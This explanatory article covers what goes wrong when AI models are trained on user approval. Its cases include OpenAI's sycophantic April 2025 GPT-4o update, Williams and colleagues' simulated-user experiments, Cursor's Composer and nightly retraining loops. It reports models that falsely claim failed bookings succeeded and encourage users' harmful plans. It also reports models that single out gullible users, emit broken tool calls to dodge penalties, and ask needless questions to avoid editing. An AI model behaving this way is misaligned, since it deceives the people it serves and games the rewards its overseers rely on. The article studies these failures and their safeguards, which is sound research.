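However, most of that gain didn't depend on what users had said. When Llama rewrote answers from scratch, without seeing the complaint, training on the results still raised its win rate to 46.3%. The complaints added 5.7 points to a gain of 13.8. On AlpacaEval, rewrites with and without complaints led to nearly the same score, 35.2 against 34.7. Knowing the user's preferences added only 3.4 points to the win rate and 0.9 points on AlpacaEval, where the questions have nothing to do with any particular user. The feedback seems to help mainly with adapting answers to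 individuals, and less with improving the model in general.

The rewrites improved results on the user-based test by 23.4 points when a scoring model removed poor examples, but by only 2.5 points without this filter. Conversations from 1,268 people also gave better results than a similar amount of data from only 10.

Jin and colleagues also used a fixed dataset. They kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, to avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's text. Some complaints may therefore refer to faults that the new answers don't have. In a separate experiment, feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the users were simulated and pointed to errors that human annotators had already found. The team expects much larger gains from a live loop, but its experiments can't confirm this.

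### Trained on old logs, tested on live users

A fixed dataset can still produce a model that works well in a live service. Alibaba's Medication AI Assistant asks people about their symptoms and recommends over-the-counter medicines. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained it on records of conversations between patients and human experts. The assistant learns from what the expert did next, rather than from whether the patient seemed satisfied.

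For each point in a conversation, a language model reads the rest of the record and lists the important facts that the expert went on to collect. If there are none left, the right decision is to stop asking. The assistant then proposes its own next step and receives a reward, which, apart from an adjustment for things like format and length, is:

R = S × (1 + βQ)

S is 1 if the decision to continue or stop matches the expert's, and 0 if it doesn't. Q is 1 for a question about one of the missing facts, 0.5 for a relevant but less precise question, and 0 for an irrelevant one. β sets how much the question's quality counts. If β is 1, a question asked at the right time scores 2 if it is precise and 1 if it is irrelevant, but any question scores 0 if the assistant should have stopped.

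Wei and colleagues first tested the method on 2,000 conversations between pharmacists and patients, keeping 400 for evaluation. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of precisely targeted questions from 13% to 41%. The model also stopped correctly in 93% of cases, up from 16%. Training the same model to imitate the pharmacist's next question raised correct stopping only to 74% and reduced the share of precise questions to 8%.

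For the live service, Alibaba used a larger model and more than 100 times as much data. In a four-week A/B test, the new assistant collected complete information in 93% of conversations, and 88% of its questions were good. The control group used the previous model, but the paper doesn't include that model's results, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Conversations with the new assistant led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those in a service run by people. That comparison used the human service's past records rather than a randomised control group, so differences in customers, prices or season could explain part of the gap. A higher purchase rate also doesn't show that people bought the right medicine.

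The assistant continues to change after release. Software does most of the work, but the process isn't automatic in the way Composer's is. Alibaba looks for conversations that were ambiguous or went badly, and experts review them and decide what counts as a good question. Their judgments go into a small set of examples that Alibaba uses to correct the scoring model before training the assistant again.

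## What happens when an assistant is trained on its users' approval?

Alexa's rewriting system and Cursor's models, unlike Alibaba's medication assistant, learned from signs that users were satisfied, and a satisfied user isn't always better off. Someone who asks for an opinion on an angry email to a manager may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that calls the email brave, then send it and regret it the next day.

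*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why users reward bad answers. Some give dishonest ratings to change how the assistant behaves. Honest users like answers that support what they already believe, and they rate an answer soon after reading it, when any harm may still be weeks away. They also can't see everything the assistant did, such as a call to a booking system that returned an error.

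In a hypothetical case, an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking fails. If it reports the failure, 20% of users give a thumbs-up and 80% a thumbs-down. If it claims that the booking succeeded, the figures are reversed, because users rate the answer before they learn that it is false. With a thumbs-up scored as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, the honest report averages −0.6 and the false one +0.6. Training on these ratings makes the false claim more likely. If a user later arrives at the airport without a ticket, the reward doesn't change unless the vendor collects a second rating and links it to the first answer.

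### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update describes how this kind of signal passed several layers of checks. To update a model, OpenAI first fine-tunes it on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety, helpfulness and consistency with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

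OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company hasn't published the weights it used, but an invented example shows how such a change could matter. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on ratings, the total reward is:

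R = (1 − w) × main signal + w × ratings signal

With no weight on ratings, the honest answer scores 0.80 and the flattering answer 0.60. At a weight of 0.2, the honest answer still leads, 0.74 to 0.66. At 0.4, the flattering answer leads, 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes when the weight passes one-third, although neither signal's score for either answer changes.

Before a launch, OpenAI put each new version through these checks:

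| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged its behaviour | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no separate result |
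| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |

None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't part of the launch process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

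The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it partly measured ratings. A model trained to attract thumbs-up ratings would probably do well on that measure whether or not its answers had improved. Amazon had a similar problem when it used one model both to guide Alexa's rewrites and to measure their success.

OpenAI had good test results but misgivings from a few expert testers, and it launched the new version because users in the test had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and negative emotions, and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday it began the rollback. It later wrote that launching was the wrong decision and that it should have paid more attention to its testers.

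OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and improve its other tests. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI's account doesn't show how well these commitments worked.

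### How much the case can prove

The cause of the failure is not certain, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined the user ratings with changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company could have isolated the effect of the ratings by training the same version without them and comparing the two, but its account includes no such comparison.

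OpenAI's first statement also differs slightly from its second. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of how the company shapes its models, and attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second statement describes an additional reward signal, based on these ratings, that was introduced in that update. The company may have used ratings in some other way before. OpenAI doesn't promise in either statement to stop training on them.

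A New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, suggests that the internal warning was stronger than OpenAI's account implies. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but managers overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

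*OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, from The Decoder, reports that the newspaper also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update can't be blamed for all of these cases. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the investigation, dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, before the update, when OpenAI's leaders received a flood of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. A list of cases also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

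The April update was a periodic release that people at OpenAI approved, so it isn't evidence about online learning. A company that reviews logs and releases a new version twice a year could make the same mistake if it trained on ratings and trusted them over its reviewers. The case is evidence against replacing human reviewers with automatic tests. According to OpenAI, the offline tests and the A/B test looked good, and the only warning before launch came from people.

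### Simulated users who reward bad answers

Williams and colleagues tested the effect of repeatedly training a model on approval alone. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to produce more answers like the first group and fewer like the second, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

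The experiment covered four kinds of task, with about 128,000 opening situations:

| Task | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as gambling or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket, table or room | Any answer that didn't mention the booking system's error | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
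| Advice on trying something risky | Advice that led them to try it, because the simulation made the experience pleasant | Leave out the disadvantages |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep track of the stock so that nobody would notice. Some behaviour carried over to other tasks. A model trained only on the risky-advice task consistently told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

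In those tests, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. For the therapy-style task, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users reward bad answers and described them to the model as gullible or dependent on its advice. The model learned to give harmful advice to those users and appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

Average ratings could easily hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose 98% of users give a thumbs-up 70% of the time however the assistant behaves, while approval among the other 2% rises from 30% to 90% when it encourages their bad ideas. Overall approval rises from 69.2% to 70.4%. An A/B test would show a small improvement, and a random sample of 300 conversations would include only about six with the users at risk.

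The model could tell the users apart even without the word "gullible". In further tests, half the users rewarded harmful advice. When the only clue was that these users liked red things and the others liked blue things, the model learned to use colour preference to distinguish them. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how they continued the conversation. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with the users who rewarded them, and in 20% of conversations with the others.

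### Safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-style task. But they improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was. The tests were also poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. Models trained on users who all rewarded bad answers often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users did so, there was no difference.

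The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy-style task, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still learned from the remaining borderline cases to give harmful advice.

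In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge let through many of these subtler answers, even though it could see the failed call and had been told explicitly that hiding an error from the user was deception. Users will eventually discover that a confirmation was false, but they may never realise that the assistant talked them out of a trip because a booking system was down.

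These results show that the behaviour can arise, but the researchers don't claim to show how often it would in a real product. The simulated booking system failed every time, and risky choices turned out well for the simulated users. The model's reward came entirely from user approval, whereas OpenAI combines ratings with other signals. Llama-3-8B is also small and old by current standards. Williams and colleagues saw similar effects in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but those are also from 2024. No real people took part, because repeatedly deploying such models would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

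The simulated users are the weakest part of the experiment in tasks where they praise obviously terrible advice. They are more believable in the booking task, where even a sensible person would rate a false confirmation highly because they couldn't see any evidence that it was false.

### How Claude users rate harmful conversations

Real ratings show a milder version of the same problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's assistant, might "disempower" users by leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. In typical examples, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy, declared a partner "toxic", or wrote a complete message to a family member that the user sent unchanged.

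The study first measured how common this was in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and the researchers used Clio, a method that summarizes conversations in groups. According to Anthropic, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. Reviewers would need to read about 3,900 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a severe case of the most common type.

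Sharma and colleagues then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. This was true whether the potential disempowerment involved false beliefs, value judgments or actions. The pattern was similar across subjects, so differences in subject don't fully explain it.

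Users gave well below-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had taken on a value judgment from Claude or acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message Claude wrote and then regretted it, complaining that the words weren't really theirs. But users who appeared to have adopted a false belief, and sometimes acted on it, gave above-average ratings. They presumably didn't know the belief was false.

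The comparison can't prove that users preferred the harmful part of these conversations, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. People who click a rating button may also differ from those who don't, and Claude's classifications contain mistakes. The study does show that a thumbs-up is poor evidence that a conversation was harmless, and that a company rewarding such ratings without any correction could encourage harmful behaviour.

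The study also found that potentially disempowering conversations made up a growing share of the rated ones over the year. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or better models may make fewer basic mistakes, so that users complain about them less and emotional conversations become a larger part of the feedback. If so, a reward based on ratings could end up measuring something different as the assistant improves, even if nobody at the company changes it.

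### Finding faults with ratings

Ratings are still worth collecting. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The regretted messages to relatives also affected Claude's ratings, and no test of factual accuracy would have shown that a user was embarrassed by them.

A team can use ratings to choose which conversations to read without using the ratings as a training reward. Reviewers need to read some highly rated conversations too, because a team that investigates only thumbs-down ratings will miss the user who is grateful for confirmation of a false belief. Rated conversations can also help check other tools. In a study of how people use Claude, Anthropic tested the model's classifications against human judgments on conversations that users had agreed to share, for instance by submitting feedback.

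Sharma and colleagues, whose data came mostly from 2025, write that human feedback is still central to training assistants, although companies now add artificial examples based on written principles. Companies that continue to reward approval can limit the damage in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

### Limiting the weight of approval

The clearest evidence on how the weight given to user approval affects an assistant comes from a live test in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). The researchers used a model to predict whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction on an answer, and made its predictions one of several reward signals. They randomly assigned users to versions that gave the prediction no weight, moderate weight or high weight. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by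 28% with the high one.

Signs of reward hacking also appeared, mostly in the high-weight version, which began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because users react more warmly to a friendly goodbye than to further help. The result supports keeping the weight low, since the moderate version gained about a third as many extra reactions as the high-weight version, with less of the unwanted behaviour. But the test measured success by Love reactions, so it can't show whether the moderate version was more useful to users.

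A low weight on user ratings protects users only if another signal penalises the fault that the ratings reward. In the invented example, the honest answer beat the flattering one at low weights because it scored higher on the main signal. If both answers had scored 0.7 on that signal, the flattering one would have won even with a 1% weight on ratings. This is a particular danger when the other signals cannot check the truth, for example when a user describes a quarrel and asks who was right.

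### Waiting for a later judgment

After the April update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback. The ratings of Claude conversations offer some support for this, because users who had acted on bad advice and regretted it gave lower ratings. Asking users to rate a conversation again a week later might catch more of these cases. However, users in the same data who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied, so the method would fail in those cases.

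Return visits are a worse measure of whether users benefited than delayed ratings. A person may come back because the assistant solved a problem, or because they have become dependent on it. According to the New York Times investigation, staff who were worried about ChatGPT's tone were overruled because users tended to come back.

Companies can instead measure effects on users' lives directly. MIT Media Lab and OpenAI researchers ran a series of studies of emotional conversations with ChatGPT and found that both the model's behaviour and the user's could affect social and emotional well-being. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to well-being. Such studies can help a company decide whether its reward is sensible, but they take far longer than collecting a rating and involve far fewer people,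 so they can't supply a reward for millions of individual answers.

### Separate checks

OpenAI's plan to test for sycophancy before each launch is a reasonable response to a known fault, but simulations by Williams and colleagues give reason to doubt that a general test will be enough. Their most harmful models could pass public tests because the tests didn't include the users or situations that led to the harmful behavior. The researchers suggest examining a model's answers to the same kinds of requests it received in training. For a live assistant, this would mean sampling sensitive conversations separately and checking how the assistant treats people who seem vulnerable, rather than relying on an average across all users.

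A check also has to cover more than one answer at a time. Anthropic says its current safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss a pattern that develops over a long conversation. It also expects that reducing sycophancy won't be enough, because many users ask the assistant to make their decisions for them. Refusing every such request would make the assistant less useful and sometimes be wrong, especially when someone in a crisis needs clear instructions.

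Sharma and colleagues tested one existing safeguard, a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are expected to like them. Theirs had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. They wrote 360 requests designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest.

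Selection neither reduced the share of disempowering answers nor increased it much. The raw ratings would suggest a worse result, so the broader training may have offset some of users' preference for such answers. However, the requests were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was inconsistent. The preference model also sometimes chose a disempowering answer when Claude had written a better one among the 32. The researchers argue that a preference model would select the better answer reliably only if it were trained specifically to favor answers that support users' ability to judge and act for themselves.

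## Do errors build up when each update shapes the data for the next?

A reward that favours bad answers does harm the first time a company trains on it. In an automatic feedback loop, the company soon trains again, on conversations with the updated version. That version answers differently, so users behave differently, and their behaviour becomes the next round of training data. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) contrasts this with most machine-learning theory, in which the data doesn't depend on the model learning from it.

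A model can improve when each update shapes the data for the next. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a "virtuous cycle" in which a better model produces better records to learn from. The same mechanism can also make a model worse.

### How a wrong lesson spreads

Suppose the invented electronics shop trains its assistant every night on the conversations that ended with a thank-you. The assistant gets 100 refund requests a day. At first it completes half of them and only claims that a refund is on its way for the rest. Customers can't tell the difference yet. They thank it for 40% of the real refunds, which involve tedious questions about the order, and for 60% of the false promises. After each night's training, the share of requests it completes matches the share of real refunds in the conversations it just trained on.

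| Day | Refunds completed | Lessons from real refunds | Lessons from false promises | Customers who said thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| 3 | 31 | 12 | 42 | 54 |
| 4 | 23 | 9 | 46 | 55 |

If the shop had kept training on the first day's conversations, the number of falsely promised refunds would have stayed at 40. It grows because each day's false promises become training data for the next day's assistant. Meanwhile, the share of customers who say thanks also grows.

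In this example, the odds that the assistant completes a refund change each night by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × (share of successes accepted / share of failures accepted)

Here the factor is 40/60, or two-thirds. If customers had thanked the assistant for 60% of real refunds and 40% of false promises, the factor would have been 1.5, and the assistant would have improved from 50 refunds to 77 by day 4. So a loop can improve an assistant even when many of its lessons are wrong, as long as it accepts successes at a higher rate than failures. But real training doesn't copy proportions this exactly, and when there are only a few lessons, one mistake can outweigh the rest.

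### Alexa forgot its own fixes

Amazon had a related problem with Alexa's rewriting system, which learned from users' rephrasings how to replace failed requests. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes two errors that appear when such a system does not account for its own effect on users.

In one example, Alexa often mishears a request for the song "Team" as "play theme", and users rephrase. The system learns to replace "play theme" with "play team by lorde". Users then get the song and stop rephrasing. But the original system ignores its own rewrites, so "play theme" now appears to work by itself. The system drops the rewrite, users rephrase again, and after enough failures the system relearns the same fix.

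Amazon could instead treat every rewrite as a step in the conversation, but this causes the opposite error. Suppose "play la da dee" works until a faulty rule changes it to "play lady". When users object, the system counts their objections against the original request, which then seems to need rewriting even though the rewrite caused the objections. The system may recover slowly or not at all.

The correction depends on how well each rewrite performs. The system compares users whose request it rewrote with users whose request it left alone, and calculates α, the probability that the rewrite has the higher success rate. It also calculates ρ, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the user's next request resembles the rewrite in spelling and sound. It then gives a weight to each possible step:

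- from the request to the rewrite: α
- from the rewrite to the user's next request: β = αρ
- from the request straight to the next request, ignoring the rewrite: γ = 1 − αβ

In the earlier example, a request succeeded 8 times out of 10 with a rewrite and 3 times out of 10 without it, so α is about 0.985. If ρ is 0.8, γ is about 0.22, and the system mostly keeps the rewrite in its account of what happened. If the two success rates were swapped, α would be 0.015 and γ almost 1, and the system would ignore the rewrite almost entirely.

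When Amazon repeatedly retrained both versions on new feedback, the old one got worse at choosing rewrites, while the corrected one improved. In an A/B test of nearly six weeks, the new system produced 22.7% (in German) to 31.2% (in French) fewer defects than the old one. Some of that gain came from better handling of conversations with several turns. But in an offline test of deciding which requests to rewrite, the correction alone raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.55, compared with 0.26 for the better conversation handling alone.

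The correction helps the system determine whether the request or the rewrite caused a failure. It doesn't help the system judge whether a user was satisfied, because a separate model makes that judgment, and any mistakes that model makes carry over. The correction also needs enough examples with and without each rewrite, which rare requests don't provide. As with Thompson sampling, a long record of success makes the system slower to respond when a popular rewrite stops working. Amazon relied on other checks, which it updated more often, to limit the damage.

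### Composer's broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

When a loop retrains a whole model, the model can also learn to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor found two cases of this in Composer's live training.

Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Its model, Composer, began to produce broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these calls never earned a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time. A real attempt then averages −0.6, while a broken call brings no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earned −1 in this example, it would score worse than the average real attempt.

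The other case was harder to spot because programmers want an agent to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask these questions when an edit was risky. The reward never pushed Composer back toward editing, and its editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't intervened. Jackson and colleagues caught this by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward to stabilise the rate. They don't say how they discovered the broken tool calls.

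Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because every part of the system that collects and scores reactions is another thing the model can exploit. But they argue that it also makes reward hacking easier to notice, because real users want their work done and object when it isn't, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, gives the argument some support in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says a model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and behaves differently there. Live use would reveal habits that such a simulation hides.

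However, Cursor's examples only partly support this argument. The company says it noticed the missing edits by tracking a statistic, and it mentions no user complaints. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model "by definition". That is true, but in both cases the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Users of a live system also put up with each fault until someone fixes it. Cursor's argument is most convincing for failures that programmers can see, such as code that doesn't run. Users are much less likely to expose a hidden security flaw or an answer that flatters them.

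### A model that trained every night for a year

Most tests of learning from feedback are too short to show whether errors build up. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), for instance, reports that an 8-billion-parameter model kept improving in a second round of training on simulated feedback, but the test ended after that round. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran a nightly loop for much longer, in 127 simulated "lives", most of which lasted from two weeks to a year.

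Each life began with a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba that had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. The model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. At night, the system trained a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, on the accepted attempts and some recent lessons. Regular exams measured the model's progress on tasks it never trained on.

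Most of the lives used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. The exam score ran from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, Kongsilp gave five judges five lives each, though one of the lives that judged themselves crashed early:

| Who chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome, which a deployed system wouldn't know | 63 |
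| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model, reviewing its own attempt | 27 |
| The model, after also hearing the user's words | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

The models that learned from their own judgments did well at first, averaging 55 after a week, or 45 with added input from the user, but all had declined by day 14. To see whether they would recover, Kongsilp ran the version with user input five times, for a year each. These runs peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, returned to their starting level by day 14 and finished the year at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 on. Four adapter designs, some intended to protect earlier learning, failed to stop the decline.

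A larger model showed a similar rise and fall on maths problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each question 32 times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. On the hardest of three datasets, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model gave nearly the same final answer to every question, so its answers agreed and earned the highest possible reward. Training remained stable when the "correct" answers came from the original model, which didn't change.

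### Polite thanks for a failure

Kongsilp also tried a judge that the nightly training couldn't change, a separate small model that read the user's request, next action and words, but not the assistant's work. The first version did fairly well with users who reacted plainly. Four of its five lives scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, although none learned from more than seven attempts.

Kongsilp then made the simulated users more realistic. Some gave up politely, and others replied vaguely or moved on without comment. In one case, a shopper wanted loafers and the assistant bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second version of the judge gave this reaction the top score, and the failed attempt became a lesson.

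In three of the five lives with this judge, the model learned from between one and three such failures on the first night. Its scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. Once a model stops buying anything, all its attempts fail, but users still thank it for some of them, and at least 96% of the lessons in these three lives were failed attempts. The other two lives reached 55 and 57, close to the average of 62 for models that learned from true outcomes.

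The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if they had not. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Because it was more cautious, it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%.

For two weeks, four of the five lives with the stricter judge scored 53 to 60, close to the upper bound of 63. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single reply that politely gave up on the first night. The other four then declined too, scoring 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, by which point they were no better than models that judged themselves.

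Bad lessons don't readily explain this slow decline, because only 2% to 10% of the lessons in these four lives were failures. These lives had only about two lessons a day, while lives that learned from true outcomes had 20 or 21. Kongsilp suspects that this scarcity may be part of the cause but has no proof, and lives with even fewer lessons held their gains in the earlier 14-day experiment. Limiting a model to two true successes a day would help show whether scarcity contributes to the decline.

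### Users who couldn't see the result

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a customer service test in which the assistant changes records in a database that the customer can't see. The judge usually interpreted these customers correctly, since their thanks were sincere, but the assistant had failed in 80% of the conversations the judge accepted as lessons. One customer thanked the assistant for cancelling flights, though it hadn't completed the task.

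The larger model practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days. The exam also included telecom tasks, which it never practised. The table gives the share of tasks it completed, averaged over three lives:

| What the 1.7B model learned from | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| Customers' reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

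Learning from reactions ruined the model's performance on airline tasks. But even training only on correct lessons lowered its overall score, from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often, so the training may have narrowed its skills. This explanation is tentative, because the exams were small and Kongsilp ran no lives without training for comparison.

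### What the correlation can show

Across 97 of the two-week WebShop lives, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (correlation −0.81). Excluding the lives that learned from true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61.

Part of this relationship is circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges, because bad lessons can ruin a model and a ruined model also produces bad lessons. The first night is a better test, since all lives began at about the same level. Of the 20 lives in which a separate judge read the user, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 ended that low. The lowest, which had never learned anything, ended at 6.

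These experiments give reason to worry about long, unattended training, but they are a weak basis for predicting what would happen to ChatGPT or Composer. The paper is a preprint by a single author, whose company funded it. All the users were simulated, most conditions had only three to five lives, and the models were tiny by current standards. A larger model might judge itself better. The third judge's labelling guide also contained an example almost identical to the problem that had made the second judge fail, so its later success on WebShop is less surprising. Conditions in which the judge didn't know the true outcome also included retrying failed purchases and learning from the comparison, so the conditions differed in more than their judges.

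The skill learned in WebShop was also very simple. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of exam tasks. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it did so in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. It had mostly learned to finish by clicking "Buy Now", and in the "collapse" it stopped doing so. A skill that a model can learn from very little data may also be unusually easy to destroy with a few bad examples.

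With those limits, the loop kept its gains for months only when it learned from true outcomes on tasks of a single kind. When it learned only from users' reactions, it held up for two weeks at most, and only if users could see the result and the judge filtered out nearly all failures. A vendor can get closer to the better case by using outcomes that software can verify. For example, the shop could check its payment records for the refund instead of relying on the user's thank-you.

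### Watching for drift

The payment records would also help with monitoring, because a company is most likely to notice drift in a measure that the loop isn't trying to improve. Cursor's editing rate is one example. Another comes from Meta's series of models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The loop wasn't fully automatic, because staff tested each version before release, but Meta used each version's conversations to train the next.

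*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed update to Meta's chat characters, the twelfth version. Meta used a reward model, trained on human preferences, to compare each version's answers with those of its predecessor. The reward model rated version 12's answers better on 70.7% of prompts from users, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from Meta's internal testing. An A/B test then showed almost no change in how many people used the characters and a 2.9% fall in how much they used them. Meta concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model. It now treats a large gap between the two percentages as a warning, and aims to keep the rate at which the reward model favors a new version below 65%. The next three versions did better, at least on engagement.

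A signal that predicts users' reactions well still needs other checks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the model's predictions of "Love" reactions correlated at 0.95 with the real rates across ten past updates. The researchers still recommend using it to approve changes only alongside separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mainly measures positive tone.

### Mixing in older data

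A model can also lose old skills while it learns new ones, even if all the new training data is correct. The usual defence is replay, which mixes some earlier training data into each update. For instance, Meta included older Llama data in its training to preserve the models' general abilities.

Replaying a small amount of earlier material can limit the damage from further training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model that had practised repeatedly on the same solutions lost an extra 13.1 points after further training. When earlier material made up 6.25% of each batch, the extra loss was 1.1 points, small enough to be chance. The researchers tested replay only in their gentler form of further training.

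The earlier material can come from sources other than users' conversations, which a vendor may have promised to delete. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports good results from combining public web text with a penalty for moving too far from the old model. In a toy experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a frozen copy of the model generated examples of its earlier tasks, and training on those examples eliminated forgetting.

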